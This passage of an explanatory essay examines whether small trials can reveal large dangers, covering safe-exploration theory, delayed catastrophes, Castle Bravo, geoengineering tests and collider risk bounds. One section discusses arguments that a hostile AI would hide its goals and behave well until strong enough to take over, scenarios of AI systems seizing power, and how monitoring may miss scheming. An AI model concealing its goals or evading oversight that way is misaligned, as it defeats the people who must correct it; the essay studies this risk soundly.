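They also prove that in some cases no program, however cautious, can guarantee good results. Suppose there are *T* rounds, and every situation is at distance *T* from the familiar. The routine may gain 1 every time or lose about *KT* every time, and the program cannot find out which without acting. If it acts even once, it may lose about as much as it could gain over all the rounds. If it never acts, it may give up a total gain of *T*.

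For less extreme cases, the program acts only within a trusted region around what is familiar. The radius of this region is the natural logarithm of the number of rounds, or about 7 for a thousand rounds and 14 for a million. The program divides the region into small cells and stops acting in a cell once the results there show that acting is harmful. If the situations keep coming from the same source, the program's average shortfall compared with a perfectly informed program approaches zero as the number of rounds grows, but this can take extremely long when situations vary in many ways.

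This is a precise version of the case for small steps, and it depends on dangers increasing gradually. If a slightly less familiar situation could suddenly be disastrous, results from similar situations would give no protection. Liaw and Plaut also point out that, in their model, a program with enough rounds left could make up for any single mistake. The guarantee does not extend to extinction, because extinction leaves no further rounds.

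### Generations that try too much or too little

Liaw and Plaut's program bears its own losses and benefits from everything it learns. But when people test a technology over many generations, some risk other people's lives, and later generations inherit the knowledge. In *Intergenerational Experimentation and Catastrophic Risk*, Pitsuwan (2022) asks how much each generation would experiment in this situation if it cared only about itself.

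In one model, each generation lives for two periods and decides in its youth whether to use a risky technology. The young get all the benefit, but a catastrophe harms both young and old. If the technology is used without a catastrophe, people become more confident that it is safe. Each generation uses it only if the chance that it is dangerous is below some cutoff. The best cutoff for one generation depends on what it expects the next to do, so a range of cutoffs can persist.

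Some generations may experiment too much because they ignore the harm to the old, and they may reason that if their successors will take the risk anyway, they might as well have the benefit first. Others may experiment too little because a harmless trial makes the next generation more likely to continue, which endangers the generation that ran the trial in its old age. Each generation also ignores the value of its results to people born much later.

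Suppose using the technology is worth 0.2 to the young and a catastrophe costs each living person 1. If the technology is dangerous, each use has a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Pitsuwan's formulas then give these cutoffs, which depend on how much weight people give to the next period compared with the present one:

| Weight on the next period | Temporary catastrophe: generations' cutoffs | Temporary catastrophe: best cutoff | Permanent catastrophe: generations' cutoffs | Permanent catastrophe: best cutoff |
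|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32–53% | 27% | 23–32% | 14% |
| 0.9 | 28–73% | 58% | 17–28% | 10% |
| 0.99 | 27–79% | 93% | 16–27% | 9% |

The best cutoff is the one a planner would choose for all generations. If the catastrophe lasts only one period, the generations experiment too much when they give the future little weight and too little when they give it a great deal. With a weight of 0.9, they might happen to choose the best cutoff. A very patient planner would go ahead even if the technology was 93 per cent likely to be dangerous, because the harm would last only one period and the knowledge would be permanent.

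Pitsuwan finds that if the generations experiment too much, giving the old some power, but less than half, can correct this. The old gain nothing from the technology, so if they had as much power as the young, society would always experiment too little with a temporary danger.

When the catastrophe is permanent, the very patient planner's cutoff falls from 93 to 9 per cent. The generations also become more careful, but not nearly enough. Each generation counts the damage only during its own lifetime, so in this example every cutoff they might settle on is too high, whatever weight they give to the next period.

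## Whether small trials reveal large dangers

Small trials protect people from a large danger only if the danger appears at a small scale, and soon enough for people to act before the next step. Early users of pesticides had both advantages, since more spray killed more bees and beekeepers soon noticed. Liaw and Plaut's cautious program also depends on dangers increasing gradually. But some dangers appear only above a threshold. A bridge that carries 39 tonnes without trouble may collapse under 40. Other dangers take a long time to appear. Asbestos can make workers ill decades after they breathe it in.

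### A limit that nobody can see

An *unknown threshold* is a level of use, not known in advance, beyond which a catastrophe is triggered. The Greenland ice sheet may have one. Scientists expect that some amount of warming would greatly speed up its melting, but they do not know how much warming that would take.

Suppose a technology causes a catastrophe if its use reaches a threshold somewhere between 0 and 100 units, and every position is equally likely. The first ten units carry a 10 per cent risk. If people reach 80 units safely, the threshold must lie in the remaining 20, so the next ten units carry a 50 per cent risk, five times that of the first ten.

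There may also be no threshold at all. If the chance of that is one half, the first ten units carry a 5 per cent risk. After 80 safe units, people can be 83 per cent confident that the technology has no threshold, but the next ten units are still riskier than the first ten, at about 8 per cent. In the earlier example of a technology that might cause a catastrophe at any use, harmless trials made the next trial safer, but all of those trials were the same size.

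The safe steps do show that the current level is safe, provided that crossing the threshold causes a catastrophe at once. Economists have studied this case since the 1970s, when Kemp asked how fast to eat a cake of unknown size. As Liski and Salanié (2026) explain in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, Tsur and Zemel found in 1994 that the best plan is to expand up to a certain level and then stop. People already somewhat above that level should stay where they are, because going further is not worth the risk and going back would not make them safer.

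### Harm that is already under way

Liski and Salanié remove this reassurance by adding a delay. In their model, passing the threshold triggers a catastrophe that strikes only later, and until then nobody can tell whether it is coming. They compare this to skating on thin ice. The ice may hold for a while after the first crack, and the skater can turn back, so the damage depends on how far the skater is from shore when it breaks. The planner in the model is worse off than a real skater, who might hear the crack.

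The *legacy* of the past is their term for the chance that past steps have triggered a catastrophe that has not yet struck. Suppose the last step had a 20 per cent chance of triggering one, and that the delay averages ten years and follows an exponential distribution, so that a triggered catastrophe has the same chance of striking each year until it does. Of 1,000 such cases, 200 have a catastrophe on the way. It strikes within a year in 19 of them, which leaves 181 among the 981 cases where nothing has happened. One year without a catastrophe therefore lowers the legacy only from 20 to about 18 per cent. After ten such years it is about 8 per cent, and it takes 32 years to fall to 1 per cent.

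People who keep taking new steps learn even less. Suppose they take ten steps, each with a 5 per cent chance of triggering a catastrophe if none is already under way, and nothing bad happens. The table gives the legacy one interval after the tenth step.

| Time between steps | Chance that a catastrophe is under way |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 39% |
| 1 year | 28% |
| 5 years | 8% |
| 10 years | 3% |

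Ten such steps have a 40 per cent chance of triggering a catastrophe, which anyone could have calculated before looking at the results. Ten monthly trials without an accident therefore teach people almost nothing.

Going slowly doesn't prevent the catastrophe by itself, either. In every row of the table, the ten steps trigger it with the same 40 per cent probability, and people who go more slowly are more confident at the end mainly because the catastrophe has already struck the unlucky ones. A slow pace helps if people can survive the catastrophe and stop, or if they use the time to find some earlier sign of it. It also means fewer steps in any given century.

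The exponential distribution is an optimistic assumption here because it implies that some harm could appear immediately. If the harm could not appear for at least ten years, as with many cancers, the legacy in the first example would still be 20 per cent after nine years without observed harm.

*Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) studies a similar problem, in which passing an unseen tipping point raises the chance of a catastrophe from then on. It compares two societies that have emitted the same total amount of a pollutant. One emitted most of it long ago, so its survival is good evidence that it has not passed the tipping point. The other raised its emissions sharply in the last few years, too recently for its survival to be much evidence of this. Total emissions alone are therefore a poor measure of how much a society has learned. The paper also finds that good news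 can justify more caution, because people who think the tipping point is still ahead have more to lose by crossing it.

### Stopping, and starting again

Someone who faces a legacy has to consider both what another step might trigger and how much damage a catastrophe already on its way would do. Liski and Salanié define a level of use for each. The *experimentation level* is where a planner would stop if certain that past steps had triggered nothing, because the benefit of a little more use would equal the expected loss from triggering the catastrophe. The *damage level* is where a planner would settle if certain that the catastrophe was coming, because the benefit of a little more use would equal the extra damage from having higher use when it struck. Both calculations discount the loss because it comes later. With an average delay of ten years and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the loss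 counts for about 77 per cent of its full size.

Their first theorem applies when the experimentation level is the lower of the two levels, which happens when cutting back would do little to reduce the damage from a catastrophe. A planner who starts from a low level keeps expanding and then stops for good somewhere between the two levels. The larger the legacy at that point, the higher the stopping level. One of their examples is a pandemic in which too many infections may cause the health system to collapse. If the planner cares mostly about the economy, the best stopping level is 50 infections (in the model's units) when no collapse can be under way, and 110 when one is certain. Liski and Salanié describe this as fatalism, since the planner has less reason to give up the benefits of expanding when a collapse is probably coming anyway.

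This theorem seems to apply to extinction, since extinction would be equally complete at any level of use. That result is uncomfortable, but it matters less than it seems to when the legacy is small. A legacy of 20 per cent reduces the expected loss from triggering a new catastrophe by only a fifth, which isn't enough to justify a step that risks everyone's lives for a modest gain. The result also assumes that nobody can stop a catastrophe once it has been triggered. If retreating might stop it, a large legacy would be a reason to retreat.

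The second theorem covers cases where the damage level is lower because cutting back would make the catastrophe much less harmful. A planner with a large legacy should retreat first. As years pass without a catastrophe, the legacy shrinks and so does the reason to hold back, until it becomes best to expand again. Returning to the highest level already reached triggers nothing new, because if the threshold lay below that level, people crossed it the first time. If the old maximum was below the experimentation level, the planner continues past it and eventually settles at the experimentation level. If the old maximum was higher, the planner stops there.

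In a version of the pandemic example where the planner cares more about deaths, infections start at 230 and the best policy begins with a complete lockdown. The lockdown is longer with a legacy of 90 per cent than with one of 10 per cent, but in both cases infections return to 230 if the health system doesn't collapse. So people who pause a technology and later resume it may be following one consistent plan.

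Liski and Salanié suggest that differing beliefs about the legacy could explain why Sweden had lenient policies during Covid-19 while Finland and Norway were strict. Sweden's state epidemiologist argued that the virus was essentially uncontainable, which they treat as a belief in a high legacy. The pandemic fits the model only loosely, so it is more useful as an illustration than as evidence. In the second theorem, a high legacy, not a low one, calls for a strict lockdown, and the first theorem has no lockdowns at all.

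### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, the first test in its Castle series. According to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), the planners expected about 6 megatons (6 million tons of TNT). The explosion released 15 megatons, 1,000 times as much as the Hiroshima bomb.

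The error concerned the fuel. A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusing heavy forms of hydrogen, including tritium. Bravo was the first American test of a solid fuel, lithium deuteride, which produces tritium during the explosion. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* reports that about 40 per cent of the lithium was lithium-6, and that scientists did not realise how much the fuel as a whole would add to the yield. The National Interest's *America's Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon Almost Killed The People* explains that neutrons from the reaction also turned the more common lithium-7 into tritium and helium. The extra tritium then fused and made the explosion much larger. Smaller bombs that used other fuels could not have revealed this property of lithium-7.

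Fallout reached the northern islands of Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away, within five hours. The authorities had to evacuate three atolls, and about 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2013) calls this the greatest single radiological disaster in American history.

*Castle Bravo*, an official history by Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), argues that the unexpected yield was not to blame for the fallout. The weapon designers had told the test's scientific leaders on 18 February that the yield might possibly be as high as it turned out to be. A 6-megaton explosion would also have contaminated the inhabited atolls, because the size of the cloud does not depend strongly on the yield. A later shot in the series released 7 megatons and still produced a cloud 45 miles wide within ten minutes. Kunkle and Ristvet also reject the popular story that an unexpected change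 of wind carried the fallout to the islands.

They blame a mistaken theory of fallout, which an earlier test had seemed to support. In November 1952 the United States had exploded a 10.4-megaton device called Mike at Eniwetok, another atoll in the same region. Nobody knew how fallout from such a large explosion would behave, so the organisers removed their own staff from the atoll and put the people of Ujelang, the nearest inhabited place, on a ship. Scientists also considered whether the explosion might cause a tsunami or cool the earth. Neither happened, and monitoring teams found puzzlingly little fallout and could account for only about 5 per cent of the radioactive debris.

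Many of those involved concluded that the missing 95 per cent of Mike's debris had risen into the stratosphere and stayed there until it was nearly harmless. They might have taken it as a warning that the monitoring was inadequate. Kunkle and Ristvet report that the planners of the Castle tests considered the earlier fears of distant health hazards unrealistic. Budgets were also tight, and the planners decided to make every effort to avoid evacuating the islanders. Much of Mike's debris may have fallen into the sea, but scientists did not measure fallout over large areas of open ocean until two months after Bravo, during another Castle test.

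The planners' safety margins allowed for errors in the quantities they had considered, but not for a mistaken picture of the cloud. They assumed that dangerous fallout could last 12 hours instead of 6, and they allowed for smaller particles, which doubled the area they treated as dangerous. But they also assumed that the harmful debris would come from a column about 15 miles wide below the stratosphere. Most of it came from a cloud about 100 miles wide in the stratosphere, and the particles were large enough to fall quickly.

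Scaling up from a small explosion also gave false reassurance. Months before Bravo, scientists took the fallout pattern from a 1.1-kiloton explosion in the Nevada desert and enlarged it to match the coming tests. The enlarged pattern placed the inhabited atolls far outside the danger zone, and it still did when they repeated the calculation after the test with Bravo's actual yield, nearly 14,000 times that of the Nevada explosion. Desert soil behaves differently from wet coral, and the winds over Nevada differ from those over the Pacific.

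Bravo is a particularly awkward case for the stepwise view because its expected yield was lower than that of Mike, an earlier test. The designers changed the fuel and the location. Morone and Woodhouse recommend relaxing precautions that prove unnecessary, and the planners thought they were doing that. But a trial with no reported harm justifies relaxing a precaution only if people would have noticed the harm. The distance kept by aircraft was one precaution that did hold. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, set it for a yield even higher than 15 megatons, and Kunkle and Ristvet think this may have prevented immediate deaths.

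### Testing a cooler climate

Cooling the earth with particles in the stratosphere raises a different problem. The effects might well grow smoothly with the amount released, but those of a small trial would be too small to detect.

Some climate scientists have argued since 2010 that a meaningful test of cooling the earth with sulphur dioxide would amount to full deployment. Engineers can spray a little of the gas from a balloon or aircraft and watch droplets form for a few minutes or hours. But a lasting programme would keep adding gas to air that already contained droplets. Current theory predicts that the existing droplets would grow and cool the earth less effectively, so the programme would need more gas. Scientists cannot check this without creating a lasting cloud, which would spread around the world.

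Weather also varies too much for a small test's effect on the climate to be visible. In 1991 Mount Pinatubo put about 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, and the planet cooled by about half a degree the next year. Eruptions in 2008 and 2009 released 1.5 and 2 million tonnes, and nobody could distinguish any effect from ordinary variation. If the variation in one year is independent of the next, a test with half the effect has to run for about four times as long for the effect to be equally clear, and a test with a tenth of the effect about a hundred times as long.

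Climate models suggest that 5 million tonnes a year would produce a clear cooling but also reduce summer rain in Africa and Asia, where more than 2 billion people might have less water and food. A test that could measure the damage to the monsoon would have to be large enough to cause it. Even if the results were bad, people would have to end the test slowly to avoid the rapid warming that Baum fears.

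The philosopher Martin Bunzl, who shares these doubts, contrasts such a test with a vaccine trial, which puts only the volunteers at risk. The Nation's *Why Geoengineering Is 'Untested and Untestable'* quotes him as writing, "You can't build a scale model of the atmosphere". The contrast is fair, although a vaccine trial can also miss a side effect that is rare or slow to appear.

Other researchers replied in 2011 that a test smaller than full deployment could still be useful. They used a climate model to estimate how large and long the test would have to be, and concluded that it could reveal something about the climate's response within a decade. According to Solar Daily's *Testing geoengineering as a solution to climate change*, short tests would work best for the parts of the climate that respond quickly. Full testing would take several decades, and scientists would still have to extrapolate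 to the centuries over which the climate changes. The team thought a sustained test would be more informative than a volcanic eruption, whose particles soon fall out of the atmosphere.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. A small test can show whether a nozzle works, and a larger one lasting ten years might show how quickly the average temperature responds. Neither would show whether the rain will fail in a particular region thirty years later. Critics are right that people in that region will care most about this question, but a small test could still rule out the method early if it failed for some simpler reason.

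Small outdoor experiments in cooling the climate can test equipment and the behaviour of particles, but they are far too small to test the effect on rainfall. Scientists have found even these hard to carry out. Researchers at Harvard planned to release up to two kilograms of particles from a balloon, but abandoned the project in March 2024 without releasing any. In May 2025 the British research agency ARIA announced funding for several small outdoor experiments.

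### The first try that counts

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that small trials cannot establish that a superhuman AI is safe. They are concerned with *alignment*, which means giving an AI system goals that its makers would accept. They expect that a system or group of systems will eventually be able to kill everyone if it tries. Systems tested before then cannot do this and can probably tell that they can't, so one with hostile goals would have good reason to behave well until it was strong enough to win. Its makers can learn from failures before that point, but nobody would be left to learn from a failure afterwards.

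Their online supplement, which *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) reproduces in its discussion, compares this to making a co-worker called Bob the dictator of a country. People might first make Bob the mock dictator of a town. But Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can throw him out, so his good behaviour there is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. Researchers could try to make an AI believe that it had a real chance to take over, but they would need a theory of how the system thinks to know whether the deception had worked. Soares had made the same point in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, arguing that some parts of a design will have to rely on such a theory working at the first high-stakes attempt.

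The argument holds even if systems improve by tiny amounts, because one of them would still be the first that could win. That threshold is unknown, since people may not notice when a system passes it. There can also be a delay, but unlike in Liski and Salanié's model, quiet years would not reduce the legacy. A hostile system waiting for an opportunity does not become less likely to strike with each quiet year. The legacy would fall only if people found evidence about the system's goals.

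Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, examines first critical tries, which are attempts where failure would leave no chance to learn from the mistake. Drinking from a new bottle of water is one, because the water might contain a deadly poison, but nobody worries about this because poison is so unlikely. Every existential risk shares this feature, so it cannot by itself show that a particular attempt is reckless. People also sometimes do difficult things correctly the first time, like landing on the moon, after learning enough from safer attempts that were sufficiently similar. For Carlsmith, a core part of the worry about AI is therefore whether weaker systems are similar enough to stronger ones.

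Carlsmith also questions whether a single system must ever reach the point where it could take over, and distinguishes four situations:

- *One system could take over alone.* Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent this by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single system.
- *Several systems could take over together, and are able to coordinate.* This is harder to prevent, because people may need some powerful systems to restrain others.
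- *Several systems could leave humans powerless without coordinating, if they all sought power at about the same time.* Cutting off their communication would not be enough, since a war, for example, might give all of them an opportunity at once.
- *The same could happen over a longer period.* This is easier to prevent, because people have more time to notice each attempt and recover from it.

If people prevented the first situation, one badly designed system could no longer destroy them by itself. They might survive its failure and learn from it, as the stepwise view requires. But they would depend on the other systems not failing in the same way, which is the weakness Wildavsky acknowledged in backups.

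### Whether weaker systems are informative

An alignment researcher in the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* objects that there would be many Bobs, each a slightly more capable AI system than the last. One would do an intern's work, a later one would manage a team, and another might run a real town. If they had hostile goals, every one of them would have to hide this perfectly while making mistakes at other tasks. The researcher finds this very unlikely and expects a series of increasingly large failures long before a system could kill everyone. The researcher also thinks it unlikely that a system would wait quietly so that a later one could take over.

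Another participant gives a further reason to expect a warning. A system with only a 10 per cent chance of taking over might try anyway if it expected a stronger rival to replace it soon. The attempt would probably fail, and people would survive to study it.

Critics in the discussion accept that weaker systems can teach researchers something, but doubt that the lessons will carry over to more capable ones. Developers who see a system scheming will train it to stop and improve their monitoring. They can't then know whether they have removed the cause or only the signs they could detect, and the monitoring won't be fully tested until a system is capable enough for its scheming to succeed. One critic adds that developers already see failures and patch them without fixing the underlying problem. The researcher partly agrees, and admits that people might explain away one failure after another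 and miss every chance to fix the problem.

The two sides disagree mostly about whether successive tests would miss a danger for the same reason. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a line of AI systems has hostile goals, and that testing one generation would have only a 10 per cent chance of revealing them. A clean result lowers the chance of hostility to about 18 per cent. If each of ten generations had an independent 10 per cent chance of revealing the hostility, ten clean results would lower it to about 8 per cent. But if the same weakness in the tests hid the problem every time, the later results would add nothing. Taking smaller steps would not correct that weakness.

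There is some reason to expect tests to differ between generations of systems, because developers give each generation new kinds of work. A problem that stays hidden in a coding assistant may appear in a system that manages people. But a more capable system may also be better at recognising a test. A review in Lawfare lists what will happen before the first superhuman system as one of three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open, and the review seems right that their book does not settle it. The book's argument shows that good test results from weak systems are not enough for confidence in strong ones, which is a weaker claim than that the first strong system will probably be hostile.

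One participant would require developers, before each step to a stronger system, to get failures close to zero on safety tests that current systems are capable of passing. This would be a *stopping rule*, a condition set in advance for halting trials or refusing the next step. Developers could fail to meet it before a catastrophe happened, which is an advantage. But another participant warns that researchers who concentrate on getting a measured failure rate to zero will mistake a falling rate for progress.

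## How the remaining risk is estimated

Developers who reduce the measured failure rate to zero still have to estimate how high the true rate might be. Ten tests without a failure are weaker evidence than ten thousand. A short calculation gives the difference, assuming that every test has the same chance of failure, *p*, and that the tests are independent.

The chance that *n* trials in a row succeed is then (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. Statisticians commonly rule out any value of *p* that would make a clean record less than 5 per cent likely. At the borderline, (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and when *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. So the highest value of *p* that remains possible is about

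3/*n*.

The *rule of three* gives an upper bound on the chance of failure after a series of trials with no failures. After 300 such trials, the bound is about 1 per cent per trial, with 95 per cent confidence. The rule doesn't estimate the chance itself, which could be zero.

In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out an estimate of *p*, the chance that a trial goes wrong. He began by treating every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *n* clean trials, each value gets a weight of (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the chance of *n* clean trials if that value is correct. The weighted average of *p* is the integral of *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is 1/((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)), divided by the integral of (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is 1/(*n* + 1). The result is 1/(*n* + 2), or 1 in 302 after 300 clean trials.

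When there are few trials, this estimate depends heavily on its starting point. It would have put the chance of igniting the atmosphere at one in two for the Trinity test and one in three for the next test. Nobody who had seen the physicists' calculations would have accepted either figure. Both formulas also assume that each trial brings a new chance of catastrophe, rather than that the same fixed facts determine the outcome every time.

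Under the rule of three, it takes about three million trials without a catastrophe to show that a risk is below one in a million. At one trial a day, that would take more than 8,000 years, and every trial would have to be at the scale in question.

Repeated trials cannot be used to show that an experiment will not destroy the world, because the trials could cause the catastrophe they are meant to rule out. If the risk were one in a million in each trial, three million trials would have a 95 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe. People can test light bulbs this way because breaking some of them is acceptable.

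### The killer strangelet

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would collide gold nuclei at close to the speed of light. Nobody had run this experiment before, so there were no past results from which to estimate the risk. When newspapers asked whether it might destroy the earth, the laboratory's director commissioned a report from four physicists. They later published a revised version, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues).

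They took the danger of a "killer strangelet" most seriously. Ordinary nuclei consist of up and down quarks. Physicists have speculated that matter that also contained a third kind, strange quarks, might be more stable than ordinary matter. A strangelet is a small lump of this hypothetical material. A positively charged strangelet would collect electrons and sit harmlessly in the surrounding matter like an unusual atom, but a negatively charged one would attract a positive nucleus and might absorb it. It could then capture electrons until its charge was negative again, and absorb another nucleus.

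*Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) describes how this process could end. At about 0.3 billionths of a gram, the strangelet would be heavy enough to sink to the centre of the earth, where it might consume the whole planet and leave a ball about 100 metres in radius.

For this to happen, strange matter would have to be stable, small lumps of it (strangelets) would have to be negatively charged and last long enough to do damage, and the collider would have to make one. Jaffe and colleagues thought each condition unlikely, especially the last. Strangelets would be cold and dense, but the collisions are extremely hot, so making one would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. A typical dangerous strangelet would also need about 22 strange quarks to come together at once. Using a model fitted to earlier experiments, they estimated that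 this would happen about once in 10⁴⁶ collisions. The collider was due to make about 2 × 10¹¹ (200 billion) gold collisions in ten years.

That estimate is very reassuring if the model is right. But physicists could not reliably calculate the properties of strange matter, and many people would want evidence that did not depend on the theory.

Laboratory searches could not supply enough evidence of safety. In *Search for Strange Quark Matter Produced in Relativistic Heavy Ion Collisions*, Armstrong, Barish and colleagues sampled about 30 billion collisions at a lower energy and found no strangelets. With 90 per cent confidence, they put the chance of making one below about 1 in 100 million per collision. The rule of three, adjusted to 90 per cent confidence, would give a limit of 2.3/*n* for *n* collisions, or about 1 in 13 billion. The published limit is more than a hundred times weaker,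 presumably because the equipment would have missed most of the strangelets. At that limit, 200 billion collisions could still produce 2,000 strangelets.

### The Moon and the exploding stars

Similar collisions have been happening in nature for much longer. Cosmic rays include heavy nuclei travelling at very high speeds, and the Moon has no atmosphere to stop them from striking the iron in its soil. If such collisions readily made killer strangelets, one would already have consumed the Moon.

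Jaffe and colleagues turned this into a *risk bound*, a figure that the risk does not exceed if certain assumptions hold. They estimated that the Moon had seen about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei over five billion years, at energies lower than Brookhaven's. Cosmic rays hit a stationary target, so anything they produce keeps moving and may break up in the lunar soil, whereas two beams that meet head-on can leave their products almost at rest. To allow for this difference, they divided the number of collisions by a million, which left the equivalent of 10²². Since the Moon survived, they took the chance of a dangerous strangelet to be below about 1 in 10²² per collision. Multiplying by the planned 2 × 10¹¹ collisions gave a bound of 2 in 100 billion over the life of the collider.

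The bound depends on which lunar collisions are similar enough to those at Brookhaven:

| Lunar collisions treated as equivalent | Bound on the risk over ten years |
|---|---|
| Iron on iron, lower energy | 2 in 100 billion |
| Nuclei about as heavy as gold on iron, lower energy | 2 in a million |
| Iron on iron, Brookhaven energy | 1 in 100,000 |
| Nuclei about as heavy as gold on iron, Brookhaven energy | none |

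The last row is the closest match, but very heavy nuclei are rare in cosmic rays. After the same allowance for break-up, the Moon had undergone about 2 × 10¹¹ such collisions, no more than the collider was due to make. Jaffe and colleagues preferred the first row because they thought that iron was nearly as good as gold for making strangelets and that lower energies were better. Both views are reasonable, but they come from the theory that the lunar evidence was supposed to test.

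Dar and colleagues noticed a further gap. If collisions produced strangelets only at a speed midway between those of the two nuclei, every strangelet made on the Moon would move too fast to survive, while those made at Brookhaven would be slow enough. They knew of no reason to expect this but looked for evidence that would apply even in that case. Cosmic rays occasionally collide head-on in space, much like the beams in a collider. A slow strangelet from such a collision would drift until a new star formed from the surrounding gas. It would then consume the star, which would explode like a supernova.

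Astronomers see fewer than about five supernovae in a typical galaxy every thousand years. Dar and colleagues assumed that astronomers would have noticed if strangelets were raising that rate by half, and calculated that the chance of making a slow strangelet was below 1 in 10¹⁹ per collision. This gives an upper bound of 2 in 100 million on the risk over ten years. If the stars burned slowly instead of exploding, the bound would be 2 in a million.

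This argument also has a gap, because a strangelet that lasted for a second would have time to start consuming the earth, but in space it would decay millions of years before it reached a star. Jaffe and colleagues accepted that both arguments fail under worst-case assumptions, so observation alone could not provide a completely satisfactory limit on the risk. They thought those assumptions were contrived, and relied on the theory.

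Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, played devil's advocate and looked for more gaps. Strangelets might become harmless when they absorbed hydrogen, which fills the space between stars, but not when they absorbed heavier nuclei on Earth. Even positively charged strangelets might be dangerous inside the Sun, where the pressure could force nuclei into them. Someone would have to carry them there, but people do send spacecraft towards the Sun and might build one with old detector parts. Kent considered this risk fairly small.

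These possibilities are far-fetched, but the bounds were also very small. Showing from observation that a risk is below 2 in 100 million requires about the same confidence in every assumption behind the calculation. A physicist who is 99.9 per cent sure that strangelets behave like ordinary nuclei in a collision has good grounds for writing a paper, but is far from sure enough to support that bound.

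### Bounds and estimates

An upper bound on the risk can be high simply because the evidence is limited. As Kent stresses, all the observations are consistent with a risk of exactly zero, which is what the accepted theory implies. So it is wrong to say that Brookhaven took a 1-in-100,000 chance of destroying the earth. But someone who relies on the bound alone has to ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were that high. Whether any of these figures is low enough is a separate question.

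The physicists at first treated the bounds as more reassuring than they were. Dar and colleagues wrote that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". But their upper bound on the risk was 2 in a billion per year, which adds up to one expected catastrophe over 500 million years. As Kent points out, the bound was therefore consistent with a high chance that the collider would destroy the earth in that time.

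The first version of the Brookhaven report had a similar problem. Its lunar bounds were ten times weaker than those in the table, and the physicists described bounds of about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew this language after Kent objected, and said in the revised version that they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. But according to Kent, the US government had authorised the collider partly on the basis of the original version, and he knew of no attempt to have it reauthorised. In April 2003 the laboratory's website was still directing readers to the first version.

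Kent later suggested how the mistake might have happened. If the collider were almost certain to destroy the earth, cosmic rays would have produced about 10,000 killer strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon would almost certainly not have survived. Its survival is therefore strong evidence against near-certain disaster. But if the collider had a 1-in-10,000 chance of destroying the earth, cosmic rays would have produced only one killer strangelet on the Moon on average. There would have been a 37 per cent chance of producing none, so the Moon's survival would be unremarkable.

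The revised bounds are also based on an average of one strangelet. By the rule of three, the usual 95 per cent standard requires an average of three. Every bound in the table should therefore be three times higher by that standard (3 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, for example), though this matters much less than the choice between rows.

### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

In 2008, CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, started a much more powerful machine, the Large Hadron Collider, which mainly collides protons. The public worried mostly about black holes. The collider could not make one under ordinary gravity, but some theories propose extra dimensions of space in which gravity would be much stronger at very short distances. If those theories are right, a collision might produce a microscopic black hole.

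In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, CERN's safety group (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) began by calculating that cosmic rays had already produced as many collisions on earth as about 100,000 of the collider's entire research programmes, and as many on the Sun as a billion. If these collisions were exactly like the collider's, the rule of three would put the risk of one programme below 3 in 100,000 based on the earth's survival, and below 3 in a billion based on the Sun's. But a black hole made by a cosmic ray might pass straight through the earth, whereas one made in the collider might be slow enough to stay.

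In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) assessed the risk from microscopic black holes by supposing that one reassuring theory after another was wrong. They first explained why such a black hole should evaporate almost instantly through Hawking radiation, then supposed that it did not. Most such black holes would start with an electric charge, and charged ones made by cosmic rays would stop inside the Earth or the Sun. Since the Earth and the Sun have survived, those black holes must be harmless if they exist.

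That left black holes that were stable and neutral. For these, Giddings and Mangano turned to white dwarfs, the extremely dense remains of dead stars, which could stop even a fast neutral black hole. What would happen next depends on the distance at which gravity returns to its ordinary strength:

- If the distance is less than about 20 nanometres (billionths of a metre), a black hole trapped in the earth would grow so slowly that the Sun would die first.
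- If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers know to be over a billion years old.

The two ranges overlap, so together they cover every case. At each uncertain point, Giddings and Mangano assumed the worst, which meant that black holes grew as fast as possible in the earth and as slowly as possible in the stars. Observations of neutron stars, which are even denser, supported the same conclusion. Giddings and Mangano gave no probability, but concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

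A larger collider needs a new analysis because it might make heavier black holes. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) already examines a proposed machine with about seven times the energy of the Large Hadron Collider.

For strangelets, Brookhaven's collider served as a smaller trial for CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Dar and colleagues' method gives weaker bounds at higher energies, because very energetic cosmic rays are rarer. For the lead collisions at the Large Hadron Collider, the safety margin would shrink by a factor of about 50,000, raising the upper bound on the risk over ten years from 2 in 100 million to about 1 in 1,000. But by 2008 physicists had measured the particles produced in the Brookhaven collisions, and the results agreed well with a simple theory based on temperature and density. According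 to Ellis and colleagues, the same theory implies that the larger collider would make fewer strangelets than Brookhaven's, if they exist at all.

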